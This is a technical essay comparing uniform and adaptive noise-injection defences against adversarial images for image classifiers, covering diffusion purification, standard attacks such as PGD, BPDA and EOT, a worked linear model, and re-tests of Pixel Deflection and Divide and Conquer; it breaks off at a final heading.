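# Adaptive versus uniform noise injection as a defence against adversarial images

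## Adversarial images, noise defences and how they are tested

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "lorry". With most trained classifiers, an attacker who can inspect the network can compute a change to the pixels that is too faint for a person to notice but turns a correct label into a wrong one. The change is called an adversarial perturbation, and the altered image is called an adversarial image.

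One family of defences adds random noise. If an adversarial perturbation is a faint, carefully arranged pattern, stronger random noise should disrupt it while leaving the object in the image recognisable. Most of these defences use uniform noise, which has the same strength at every pixel and for every image. "Uniform" refers only to the strength, as the noise itself usually follows a Gaussian distribution. Newer schemes use adaptive noise, whose strength varies by image, image region, frequency content or network feature.

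### Perturbations and budgets

Let $x$ be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, $y$ its true label and $f$ the classifier. The attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta)\neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon .$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Without it, the attack would be meaningless, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a lorry.

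Researchers measure the size of $\delta$ in two main ways. An $\ell_\infty$ budget caps the change to each pixel value, and the attacker may change every value by the full amount. An $\ell_2$ budget caps the Euclidean length of the perturbation, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, and the attacker may spread the change over many pixels or concentrate it on a few. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested published defences at budgets that are still usual: 8/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), 4/255 in $\ell_\infty$ on ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes) and 0.5 in $\ell_2$ on CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value in 256 levels, so 8/255 lets the attacker move each value by up to eight levels.

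These budgets allow quite different attacks. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation that changes each by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual $\ell_2$ budget. An $\ell_2$ attacker with a budget of 0.5 could shift every value by a little over two levels, or a single value by half the brightness range. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, measured the largest change to any one value in $\ell_2$ attacks on CIFAR-10. It averaged 0.075 against an undefended network and 0.2, at the same Euclidean length, against a network trained to withstand $\ell_\infty$ attacks. The attack on the trained network had concentrated its changes in fewer values, where the training gave less protection. Attackers could respond in the same way to a defence that protects some pixels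 more than others, by concentrating their changes on the less protected ones.

A test measures standard accuracy, the percentage of images that the classifier labels correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the percentage it labels correctly under a stated attack and budget.

### Where the noise goes in

The simplest noise defence adds fresh random noise $\eta$ to the input each time, computing $f(x+\eta)$ in place of $f(x)$. The predicted label can vary from one noisy copy to the next, so randomized smoothing classifies many copies and takes the majority label. With Gaussian noise, the size of the majority determines a provable $\ell_2$ radius within which no perturbation can change the majority label. This method requires running the classifier many times for each image, and the classifier has to work on noisy images.

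Alternatively, the defender can add noise to the input as before, then use a second network, a denoiser, to remove it before classification. Because the classifier receives an image that looks clean, an ordinary classifier works without retraining. Diffusion purification, described below, is the main example.

Noise can also go inside the network, either on the values passed between layers or on the weights. Potdevin, Nowotka and Ganesh (2019), in *An Empirical Investigation of Randomized Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, compared noise on the input, noise on the weights, noise on both, and an ensemble of randomly perturbed networks. To their surprise, noise on the input alone did best on every property they tested. But they computed their adversarial images against the undefended network, so the ranking applies only to attackers unaware of the defence.

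Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested attackers who knew about the noise and found that it gives almost no protection against them unless the network was trained with the same noise. When they added noise to the weights of a network trained without it, a standard deviation of 0.01 did not improve robustness, and 0.02 reduced the network to guessing. Training with the noise restored the accuracy and let them raise the level to 0.07, where robustness improved but standard accuracy slipped. The best layer design in their comparison, RobustNet, adds noise of 0.2 before the first convolutional layer and 0.1 before each later one, so its noise is already slightly uneven across layers.

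### Diffusion purification step by step

A diffusion model is a generative network that learns to turn noise into images by removing the noise a little at a time. In *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) used a pre-trained diffusion model as the denoiser in a defence they named DiffPure.

The forward step adds the noise. Time $t$ runs from 0 (the image as received) to 1 (pure noise), and the defender stops at a chosen time $t^*$. The noisy image at time $t$ is

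$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon ,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $a_t$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. Many implementations count discrete steps instead. In the schedule that Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used, there are 1,000 steps, and the noise variance per step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. After 100 of those steps $a_t$ is about 0.90: the image has shrunk to 95% of its contrast, and each pixel value carries Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models commonly work on pixel values between −1 and 1, and on that scale a budget of 8/255 comes to 0.063. The noise is thus some five times as large as the perturbation at each pixel.

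The reverse process removes the noise, moving from $x_{t^*}$ back to $t=0$ in small steps. At each step, a trained network estimates the score, which is the direction in pixel space in which images at that noise level become more probable. The model moves the image in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. The classifier then receives the image produced at $t=0$.

Nothing in the forward step tells attack and image apart. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) writes the input out as $x+\delta$, which gives

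$$x_{t^*}=\sqrt{a_{t^*}}\,(x+\delta)+\sqrt{1-a_{t^*}}\,\varepsilon ,$$

so the same factor multiplies the picture and the perturbation. The perturbation goes under first only because it is small. The outline of a cat is large and repeats itself over hundreds of pixels, and it survives a level of noise that buries changes of eight brightness levels. Fine texture, whiskers and small background objects are about as faint as the perturbation and go under with it. The denoiser then has to invent replacements. Nor does a fivefold margin at each pixel settle the matter, because a classifier adds up evidence from thousands of pixels.

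The choice of $t^*$ is therefore a compromise, and Nie and colleagues gave each side of it a theorem. Take the distribution of clean images and the distribution of adversarial images, and run both through the forward step. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, never increases with $t$, so with enough noise the two populations become nearly indistinguishable. That is the argument for a late stop. The argument for an early one is a bound on the distance between the purified image $\hat x$ and the clean original, which holds with high probability:

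$$\|\hat x-x\|\le\|\delta\|+\sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C+\gamma(t^*)\,C_s .$$

Here $\gamma(t^*)$ grows with the noise added up to $t^*$, $C$ depends on the number of pixels, and $C_s$ reflects a limit on the size of the score. The last two terms grow with $t^*$, while the first never shrinks. The bound is therefore smallest at $t^*=0$, when the defence does nothing, so it reflects the harm from noise but not the benefit. It is also loose, since for a CIFAR-10 image after 100 steps the middle term alone is about 27, whereas a full 8/255 perturbation has length 3.5 on the same scale. The theorems give only the direction of each effect, so the defender has to find the best $t^*$ by experiment.

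In the experiments of Nie and colleagues, standard accuracy fell steadily as $t^*$ rose, while robust accuracy climbed to a peak and then dropped. They chose $t^*=0.1$ for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 0.075 for CIFAR-10 at 0.5 in $\ell_2$ and 0.15 for ImageNet at 4/255. With one widely used network, raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.0% to 89.0%. Lee and Kim saw the same rise and fall in robust accuracy with a different attack and only five denoising steps, but their peak came at around 200 of 1,000 forward steps, twice the forward time of $t^*=0.1$. The best stopping time evidently depends on the attack and denoiser used to find it. *NADD* (2026) still describes this trade-off as the limit on purification against stronger attacks.

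DiffPure is the natural uniform baseline because it applies one noise level to every pixel and one $t^*$ to every image in a test. Much of the adaptive work starts by relaxing one of those two choices. For instance, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each image its own stopping time, and *MANI-Pure* (2025) varies the noise by frequency.

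### The standard attacks

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the workhorse. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its $\ell_\infty$ form as

$$x^{k+1}=\Pi\big(x^{k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^{k}),y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the budget. Each round computes which way every pixel should move to raise the loss, moves it by $\alpha$, and trims whatever exceeds $\epsilon$. The loss has many separate peaks, so PGD may miss the highest. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around single images and always ended at similar loss values, which is reassuring, though they granted that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

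PGD needs a usable gradient, and many defences break it, by design or by accident. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around components that are hard to differentiate. The attacker runs the real defence forwards but replaces those components with a simple stand-in when computing the gradient. A purifier returns an image close to the one it received, so its stand-in can be the identity function. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced the method and examined nine defences from a single conference. Seven relied on damaged gradients, and the paper's attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly.

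Random noise does a different kind of damage. The attacker knows the distribution of the noise but cannot know which draw the defence will make when it classifies the image. A gradient computed from one draw mixes the direction that works in general with quirks of that draw, and a step along it partly exploits noise that will never occur again. Expectation over transformation (EOT) repairs this by attacking the average. Because

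$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_\eta\big[L(f(x+\eta),y)\big]=\mathbb E_\eta\big[\nabla_x L(f(x+\eta),y)\big],$$

the attacker can draw the noise $n$ times, compute a gradient for each draw and take the mean. The method comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), where the random element was a change of angle or viewpoint. The random error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so the customary 20 draws reduce it about four and a half times. Without that averaging, a noise defence can post a high robust accuracy merely because PGD wandered.

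The averaging takes a lot of computation. An attack with 200 PGD steps and 20 draws needs 4,000 gradients per image, each computed through the whole chain of denoising steps. For that reason, Nie and colleagues and Lee and Kim measured robust accuracy on only 512 images. A sample of that size gives a standard error of about two percentage points, which is large compared with a reported gain of three points from an adaptive scheme.

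AutoAttack, by Croce and Hein, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so they need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically, each with a different loss function. A third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search on the classifier's output scores instead of gradients, so it is a useful check where gradients are misleading. The version for randomised defences averages 20 gradients per PGD step and 20 forward passes per Square Attack update. It omits the smallest-perturbation search because that attack's results lie so close to the decision boundary that a little noise undoes them.

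Lee and Kim recommend testing diffusion purification using PGD with EOT, which lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by almost 17 points more than AutoAttack did. They also advise attackers to compute gradients directly through the denoising process, or through a shortened version of it if memory runs out. Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, which saves memory by reconstructing the gradient with a numerical solver, but the solver introduces errors into the gradient.

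### The lowest figure counts

Strictly, an image counts as robust only if no perturbation within the budget changes its label. An attack tries only some of these perturbations, so robust accuracy is at most the lowest accuracy measured under any valid attack. A valid attack stays within the budget and is tested on fresh noise that the attacker could not predict. If one team measures 70% for a defence and another measures 47% at the same budget, both measurements can be correct, but the defence's robust accuracy is at most 47%, give or take sampling error.

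An image should count as defended only if it withstands every attack tried. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, pointed out that reporting only the most successful attack can still flatter a defence, because different attacks may succeed on different images. If two attacks each break 40% of a test set but have no images in common, 60% of the images withstand either attack alone and only 20% withstand both. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends the same per-image count, and AutoAttack uses it. Croce and Hein found that one network kept 20.4% accuracy under the worst single attack and 18.5% under all four combined. A randomised defence may fail on an image once through an unlucky draw, and repeating the attack often enough will accumulate such failures. For randomised defences, Croce and Hein therefore chose the attack that did better on average over five runs.

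The lowest accuracy measured under attack can overstate a defence's true robustness, usually by an unknown amount. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack, a fixed bundle of attacks, as a minimal test. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that RobustBench, a common benchmark, still ranks models by their AutoAttack results, and objects that a fixed bundle gives no evidence of how close it comes to the worst case. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own.

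### Adaptive noise and adaptive attacks

The attacks in that study are adaptive, meaning the attacker knows the whole defence and designs the attack around it. The term is unrelated to adaptive noise. An adaptive attack can target uniform noise, and a researcher can test adaptive noise with an attack that ignores the defence, although almost any defence looks good against such an attack.

Dziedzic and Krishnan tested defences against attackers who were unaware of them and attackers who took them into account. For unaware attackers, they compared Gaussian noise, uniformly distributed noise, frequency compression, reduced colour depth and a matrix-based compression. At its best setting, each method restored accuracy to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and distorted the image by about the same Euclidean distance, so the amount of distortion mattered far more than its kind. When the attacker computed gradients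 through the frequency compression, that defence's accuracy fell to zero. The similar results across methods are a reason to doubt that choosing where to add noise helps much, but they are not decisive, because none of the methods directed the distortion towards the places where an attack has its effect.

A fair comparison also has to hold standard accuracy fixed. More noise often raises robust accuracy but lowers standard accuracy, so an adaptive scheme can beat a uniform one just by being noisier overall, and a better-tuned $t^*$ might have given the uniform scheme the same gain. The comparison should test whether moving the noise to chosen places raises robust accuracy at equal standard accuracy, against an attacker who knows the defence.

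## When placing noise selectively can help: a worked model

We can use a linear classifier with twenty pixels, small enough to work out by hand, to show when moving noise from one region to another can help. The classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and returns the correct label if the total is positive. Real networks are not linear, but they behave almost linearly under small perturbations. Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends*, rewrote a standard network as a linear classifier whose weights depend on the image. Those weights change only where a perturbation switches one of the network's units on or off, and a small perturbation switches few units.

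### From noise to a shrinkage factor

Measure each pixel value from the midpoint between the two classes, and let $m_i$ be the average value of pixel $i$ for the true class. This is the class signal. The defender adds Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_i^2$ to the pixel and then denoises it. If natural images vary at that pixel with variance $v_i$ around the midpoint, the best linear denoiser multiplies the noisy value by

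$$k_i=\frac{v_i}{v_i+\sigma_i^2}.$$

Without noise, $k_i$ is 1. It falls to one half when the noise has the same variance as the pixel, and close to zero when the noise is overwhelming, so the output is then close to the midpoint whatever the input. The perturbation shrinks by the same factor as the signal.

An $\ell_\infty$ attacker moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that lowers the score, which costs $\epsilon|w_i|$ at a pixel of weight $w_i$. What remains for an average image is the margin:

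$$M=\sum_i k_i\,\big(w_i m_i-\epsilon|w_i|\big).$$

The classifier errs when the margin is zero or below. The formula ignores the noise that the denoiser leaves behind. Averaging the score over many noisy copies would remove most of that noise but not the perturbation, which is the same in every copy. The margin describes one average image and is not a provable radius.

Halving every $k_i$ halves the margin without changing any labels, so margins need to be interpreted with care. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) note in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* that multiplying their linear classifier's score by a positive number likewise does not change its decisions. It therefore helps to also calculate the attack's share of the signal, which is the amount the attack takes off the score divided by the score without an attack. When this share is 100%, the average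 image sits on the decision boundary.

### Two regions

Region A has 4 pixels, each with weight 1 and signal 0.5. Region B has 16 pixels, each with weight 0.5 and signal 0.05. Region A could be part of an object's outline, and region B a patch of faint texture. The attack can change each pixel by up to 0.1. Region A contributes 2.0 to the score, and the attack there lowers the score by 0.4. Region B contributes 0.4, and the attack there lowers the score by 0.8.

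| Defence | Signal | Attack | Margin | Attack's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 50% |
| Both regions halved | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 50% |
| A halved | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 71% |
| B halved | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 36% |
| B erased | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 20% |

Uniform noise halves both regions in this model, which leaves the share at 50% and every label unchanged. Any benefit it has in practice must come from something the model leaves out. Halving only B helps because it removes more attack (0.4) than signal (0.2), whereas halving only A hurts because it removes 1.0 of signal and just 0.2 of attack.

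A defender who looked only at the weights would have chosen the wrong region. A pixel in A has twice the weight of one in B, so the attack moves the score twice as far through it. A noise map built from weights, gradient sizes or an attention mask could easily put the noise in A, and the margin would fall from 1.2 to 0.4. Knowing where the attack does most of its damage is not enough either. Region B accounts for two thirds of the attack's effect and still would if its signal were 0.5, as in A, but halving it would then leave the attack's share unchanged at 20%. The right target is the region whose signal is weak relative to the budget, so the defender needs to know both quantities.

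### The same rule in theory, and its price

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks this rule has a stricter counterpart. Puranik, Madhow and Pedarsani (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Classification based on GLRT*, consider two equally common classes with opposite means and the same Gaussian variation in every coordinate. The minimax classifier, which has the lowest error under the worst attack, is linear, with weights

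$$w_i=\mathrm{sign}(m_i)\,\max(0,\,|m_i|-\epsilon).$$

It gives zero weight to every coordinate whose signal the attacker could reverse and shrinks the rest by the attacker's budget. For the twenty pixels above, each pixel in A gets a weight of 0.4 and each pixel in B gets zero. Dobriban and colleagues arrive at the same thresholding rule for linear classifiers.

Ignoring weak coordinates can greatly reduce standard accuracy when many of them lie just below the threshold. In one example from Puranik and colleagues, two of twenty coordinates have a signal of 1.1 times the budget and the other eighteen 0.9 times, with natural variation about as large as the budget. The minimax classifier uses only the two stronger coordinates. Calculated from their formulas, its error rate on unattacked inputs is about 6%, compared with about 0.002% for a classifier that uses all twenty. Under the full attack,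 its error rate is 44%, compared with 63% for the other classifier, so it does better but is still not far from guessing.

Their alternative, the generalised likelihood ratio test (GLRT), takes the difference between the input and each candidate class's average, subtracts whatever a perturbation within the budget could explain, and picks the class with the smallest remainder. It does not decide in advance which coordinates to drop. In that example, it made fewer errors than the minimax classifier under weaker attacks. A noise map tuned to one budget has the same weakness as the minimax classifier, because it discards the same content when the attack is half as strong or absent.

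### When the attacker can move the budget

Everything in the table holds against an attacker who knows the defence. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker already perturbs every pixel by the full $\epsilon$, so it cannot shift the perturbation wasted in B to A, whereas an $\ell_2$ attacker can.

With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, the best attack on the undefended classifier spreads the change in proportion to the weights, moving each pixel in A by 0.18 and each in B by 0.09. It lowers the score by $0.5\times\sqrt8\approx1.41$ and leaves a margin of 0.99. If the defender erases B and the attacker sends the same perturbation, half of its squared length lands on B and is removed, leaving a margin of about 1.29. But an attacker who recomputes the perturbation puts all of it on A, 0.25 per pixel, and the margin drops to 1.00. Erasing B therefore improves the margin by about 0.31 against the old perturbation but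 only about 0.01 against the recomputed one.

The recomputation is simple. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) describes it for any linear transformation $T$ placed before a linear classifier, where the attacker replaces $w$ with $T^{\mathsf T}w$ and proceeds as usual. With the shrinkage factors above, the attacker perturbs each pixel in proportion to $k_iw_i$, so the perturbation shifts towards the pixels with the least noise.

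The defence looks slightly better when measured by the attack's share of the signal, because erasing B also shrank the score. The share is 59% undefended. With B erased, it is 35% under the old attack and 50% under the recomputed one. The nine-point reduction that remains under the recomputed attack comes from a fault in the classifier, which gives B half the weight of A although B's signal is a tenth as strong. If the weights were proportional to the signal, the share would be 49% undefended and 50% with B erased, so erasing B would slightly help the attack.

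This is an instance of a theorem by Dobriban and colleagues. They proved that for two equally common Gaussian classes with the same variation in every direction, the classifier that is best without an attack is also best under an $\ell_2$ attack, as long as the budget is smaller than the length of the signal. If one class is more common, the decision threshold moves but the direction of the weights does not. For any classifier, including a deep network, some linear classifier in that same direction does at least as well on both standard and robust accuracy. On such data, suppressing weak regions can help only by repairing badly chosen weights. The theorem removes the simplest reason to expect a gain, but it does not rule one out in practice, because trained image networks may well have badly chosen weights and images are not Gaussian with equal variation in every direction.

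Keeping the noise map secret seems an unreliable defence, though the evidence is indirect. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested attackers who knew that some perturbation defence was in use but not which one. Images computed against Laplace noise, a heavier-tailed relative of Gaussian noise, cut accuracy behind a Gaussian-noise defence to 24%, from 93% without an attack, and accuracy behind frequency compression to 3%. None of these defences used a noise map.

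Drawing a fresh map at random for each image is harder to analyse. Each map gives a different classifier, and *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers* (2019) shows that the best attack on a defender who picks among classifiers at random is an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game. Computing that strategy is NP-hard in general, even for linear classifiers with two classes, when the number of classifiers grows with the size of the input. An attacker can still average gradients over maps with EOT, and this may do well, but it is not guaranteed to be the strongest attack.

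### A version tested on handwritten digits

The published method closest to erasing region B uses no noise. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) puts a "sparsifying front end" before the classifier. This front end rewrites the image as a sum of wavelets (small localised patterns of different sizes), keeps the few largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero. In the terms above, $k_i$ is 1 for the coefficients it keeps and 0 for the others.

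The task was to tell two handwritten digits apart with a linear classifier. In the later paper, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues kept 2% of the coefficients, about 16 for an image of this size. An $\ell_\infty$ attack with a budget of 0.1 reduced the undefended classifier to 0.25% accuracy. With the front end, accuracy was 98.37% when the attacker ignored it and 95.37% when the attacker recomputed the perturbation to account for it. Recomputing lowers accuracy by three points more, even though the budget is $\ell_\infty$, because each wavelet covers several pixels and the attacker can choose the sign of each pixel's change to suit the coefficients that are kept. A noise map over separate pixels would not give the attacker this freedom.

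Most of the gain remains here, unlike in the $\ell_2$ example. But the handwritten digits are unusually favourable, with bright strokes on an empty background and nearly all the signal in a few large coefficients. The theory in both papers also requires those coefficients to be large relative to the budget. Otherwise the attacker can change which coefficients are largest, and therefore what the defence keeps. Any noise map computed from the received image is vulnerable in the same way, because the attacker has already altered that image.

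Marzi and colleagues also found a result that could mislead evaluators. When they kept more coefficients, the attack designed for the defence did less damage than the attack that ignored it. The designed attack was based on the coefficients that the defence would keep for the clean image, but the perturbation changed which ones it kept. They point out that an attack recomputed in several steps would do better.

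### Restoring a region from its surroundings

The model differs most from diffusion purification in that it treats each pixel separately. A real denoiser uses the whole image. If noise has obscured a patch of fur, the denoiser can generate new fur from the outline and the neighbouring patches, so it can restore the content without restoring the perturbation.

To allow for this, let a fraction $s_i$ of the signal come back while a fraction $k_i$ of the perturbation survives:

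$$M=\sum_i \big(s_i w_i m_i-k_i\,\epsilon|w_i|\big).$$

Where weight and signal are both positive, noise raises the margin if $(1-s_i)\,m_i<(1-k_i)\,\epsilon$, meaning the signal lost is smaller than the perturbation removed. Region B meets this condition even if the denoiser restores none of its signal. Erasing region A meets it only if the denoiser restores more than 80% of that region's signal.

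How the denoiser restores content matters as much as how much it restores. Suppose it erases B and refills it by copying, setting each pixel to a tenth of A's average. This returns the signal to 2.4 but also copies the perturbation in A. The $\ell_2$ attack now needs a perturbation of size 1.20, and its share is 50%, exactly as if B had stayed blank.

Suppose instead that the denoiser identifies which class A resembles and fills B with that class's usual texture. A small perturbation in A then has no effect on B. The attack reduces the margin by 1.00, leaving 1.40, compared with 0.99 for the undefended classifier. Adaptive purification needs this kind of gain, but the gain is limited because the label now depends on A alone. An attack strong enough to reverse A will also make the denoiser fill B with the wrong texture. The refilled region adds no new evidence about the class, but it gives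 a classifier trained on whole images a whole image to work with, so strong noise in B need not reduce standard accuracy much.

Restoration can do harm if the defender reverses the roles, erasing A and restoring it from B. The $\ell_\infty$ attacker turns B's signal of 0.05 into −0.05, so the denoiser draws the wrong object in A and the score falls to −2.4. Restoration helps when the surroundings can withstand the attack, which again favours adding noise to weak regions and leaving strong ones alone.

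### Theory for noise combined with a filter

The most recent theory on the best attack against noise has little bearing on placement, but it is relevant to restoration. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, treat all the misclassified images within the budget as a region of fixed volume and ask which shape would defeat each defence. Against noise, the worst shape is a thick ball at the edge of the budget, because a randomly displaced image stays inside it. Against a filter that pulls images back towards their clean versions, the worst shape is a thin filament reaching close to the clean image. The two defences compensate for each other's weaknesses, because noise easily moves an image out of a filament and a filter works well against a distant ball.

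Their filter multiplies a small perturbation by a matrix whose eigenvalues correspond to the $k_i$. An attacker can cancel this by applying the inverse matrix beforehand, if the budget allows, but cannot recover any direction whose eigenvalue is zero. In the twenty-pixel model with B halved, cancelling the shrinkage takes a perturbation of length 0.79, well over the budget of 0.5. A perturbation proportional to $k_iw_i$ lowers the score by the same 1.41 with a length of only 0.63, because it reduces the perturbation on B instead of increasing it.

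The theory assumes that the noise has the same strength everywhere and that the filter leaves clean images unchanged while damping every deviation. In the notation above, $s_i$ is 1 and $k_i$ is below 1, which amounts to assuming the restoration condition. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that every real filter breaks this assumption.

They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with noise, with a bilateral filter and with both. The filter averages each pixel with nearby pixels of similar colour, a crude way of restoring it from its surroundings. Under an attack with EOT, accuracy was 1.2% with the filter alone, 12.0% with noise alone and 18.9% with noise followed by the filter. Standard accuracy was 68.5% with noise and 67.9% with both, so the comparison is nearly fair. On a ten-class set of larger photographs, the advantage almost disappeared, with 36.1% for noise alone and 37.1% for both,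 a difference smaller than the reported spread.

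## Noise placed where the classifier looks

A defender who wants to add more noise to some regions of an image than to others needs a map of those regions, and can build one from the outputs of the classifier's inner layers each time it runs. These outputs are grids of numbers called channels, each recording how strongly a learned feature is present at each location. Combining the channels gives a heat map that is usually brightest over the object.

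Two published defences use maps of the image regions that most influence the classifier, but in opposite ways. Pixel Deflection mostly disturbs pixels away from the object, while Divide and Conquer adds its strongest noise to the region the map highlights.

### Pixel Deflection

*Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (Prakash, Moran and colleagues, 2018) starts from the observations that classifiers tolerate a fair amount of ordinary noise and that most attacks spread their changes over the whole image, regardless of where the object is. If the background holds much of the perturbation and little of the object, changing pixels there should disrupt the attack with the least harm to classification.

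Their heat map for a class $c$ at location $u$ is the class activation map

$$H_c(u)=\sum_k w_k^c\,f_k(u),$$

where $f_k(u)$ is the value of channel $k$ in the last convolutional layer and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that channel for class $c$. The usual choice of $c$ is the predicted class, but under attack the prediction is probably wrong. Prakash and colleagues therefore combine the maps of the five most probable classes, halving the weight each time:

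$$\hat H(u)=\sum_{i=1}^{5}\frac{H_{c_i}(u)}{2^i}.$$

They then divide by the largest value, so that the brightest location scores 1.

The defence picks a pixel at random and draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the map value at that pixel is below the number, the pixel takes the value of another pixel chosen at random from a small window around it. A pixel at the peak of the map therefore never changes, and a pixel where the map is zero changes whenever the defence picks it. The defence makes 100 such attempts, which affect about 0.1% of the pixels. (The map controls how often a pixel changes rather than by how much, so this is adaptive noise only in a loose sense.)

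A denoising step then rewrites the image as a sum of wavelets and shrinks every coefficient towards zero, by an amount that depends on the image and the wavelet's scale. This smooths over the replaced pixels and some of the perturbation.

Prakash and colleagues decided against removing the background altogether, which an earlier scheme had done, because classifiers often depend on it. An aeroplane, for example, is harder to recognise without sky around it. Replacing a few pixels leaves this context intact.

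The study compared random placement with placement by the map, making it one of the few direct tests of the idea. The attacks caused some images to be misclassified, and the figures below give the percentage of these that the defence returned to the correct label. The fast gradient sign method takes a single gradient step, and its iterated version takes several. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.

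| Defence | Fast gradient sign | Iterated version | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 73.5 | 88.0 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Placement by map | 74.6 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 95.2 |
| Map and wavelet denoising | 76.9 | 92.7 | 94.8 | 98.1 |

The map raises accuracy by 1.5 points on average but slightly lowers it against DeepFool. Wavelet denoising adds another 2.6 points. Most of the recovery happens without the map. In a separate test, wavelet denoising with no replaced pixels gave 95.4% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack. None of these attacks was adapted to the defence.

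### The re-test of Pixel Deflection

Prakash and colleagues presented the pixel replacement as an obstacle to attackers because it is not differentiable. They left out PGD, saying that it does not scale well to large images.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, ran PGD against the released code, using BPDA to get past the replacement step. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, they reduced accuracy on ImageNet to 0% and could force a randomly chosen wrong label 97% of the time. Because the defence is random, they counted a forced label as a success only if it appeared in nine runs out of ten.

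The re-test showed that Pixel Deflection does not stop informed attackers, but it gives little information about whether the placement of the noise matters. Athalye and Carlini attacked the whole pipeline, and replacing a hundred pixels disturbs an image so little that the defence would probably have failed wherever those pixels were. In the same note, they reduced the accuracy of a second defence to 0% as well. That defence was a trained denoiser with no random element and no map.

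The re-test does undermine the 1.5-point gain from the map. Athalye and Carlini point out that the unaware attacker is deliberately weak. A small advantage against it is poor evidence that a map will help in a harder setting.

### Divide and Conquer: building the mask

Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, reversed the placement and replaced the wavelets with a diffusion model. They argue that a perturbation does most of its damage where the classifier focuses, so the defence should add strong noise there and weak noise elsewhere to preserve the rest of the image.

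Their map comes from several depths of the network. Image classifiers typically consist of a few blocks of layers, four in the networks used here. For block $b$, with channels $A_{b,1},A_{b,2},\dots$, the method computes at every location

$$G_b=\Big(\sum_i |A_{b,i}|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

stretches the result to the size of the image, and applies a spatial softmax, which turns the values into positive numbers that add up to 1 over the image. Call the result $H_b$. The mask is the union of the pixels above a threshold $\tau$ in any block:

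$$\mathcal M=\bigcup_b\,\mathbf 1[H_b>\tau].$$

It equals 1 at pixels due for strong noise and 0 elsewhere.

Pei and colleagues call $H_b$ an attention map, but its formula uses neither a class nor a gradient. A pixel is bright when the channels respond strongly there, even if the response does not favour the predicted label, so a sharp edge in the background could also be bright. One advantage of $H_b$ over the class activation map is that it does not need a correct prediction.

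The forward step then uses two times, $t_l$ for the larger amount of noise and $t_s$ for the smaller. With $x_t$ as the received image noised to time $t$, the starting point is

$$\mathcal M\odot x_{t_l}+(1-\mathcal M)\odot x_{t_s},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. On CIFAR-10 the best settings were $t_l=0.2$ and $t_s=0.05$, on either side of the 0.1 that Nie and colleagues chose for DiffPure. On the 1,000-step schedule described earlier, those times correspond to noise with standard deviations of about 0.58 and 0.17. The noise is thus roughly nine times as large as an 8/255 perturbation inside the mask and three times as large outside it.

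### Removing two levels of noise

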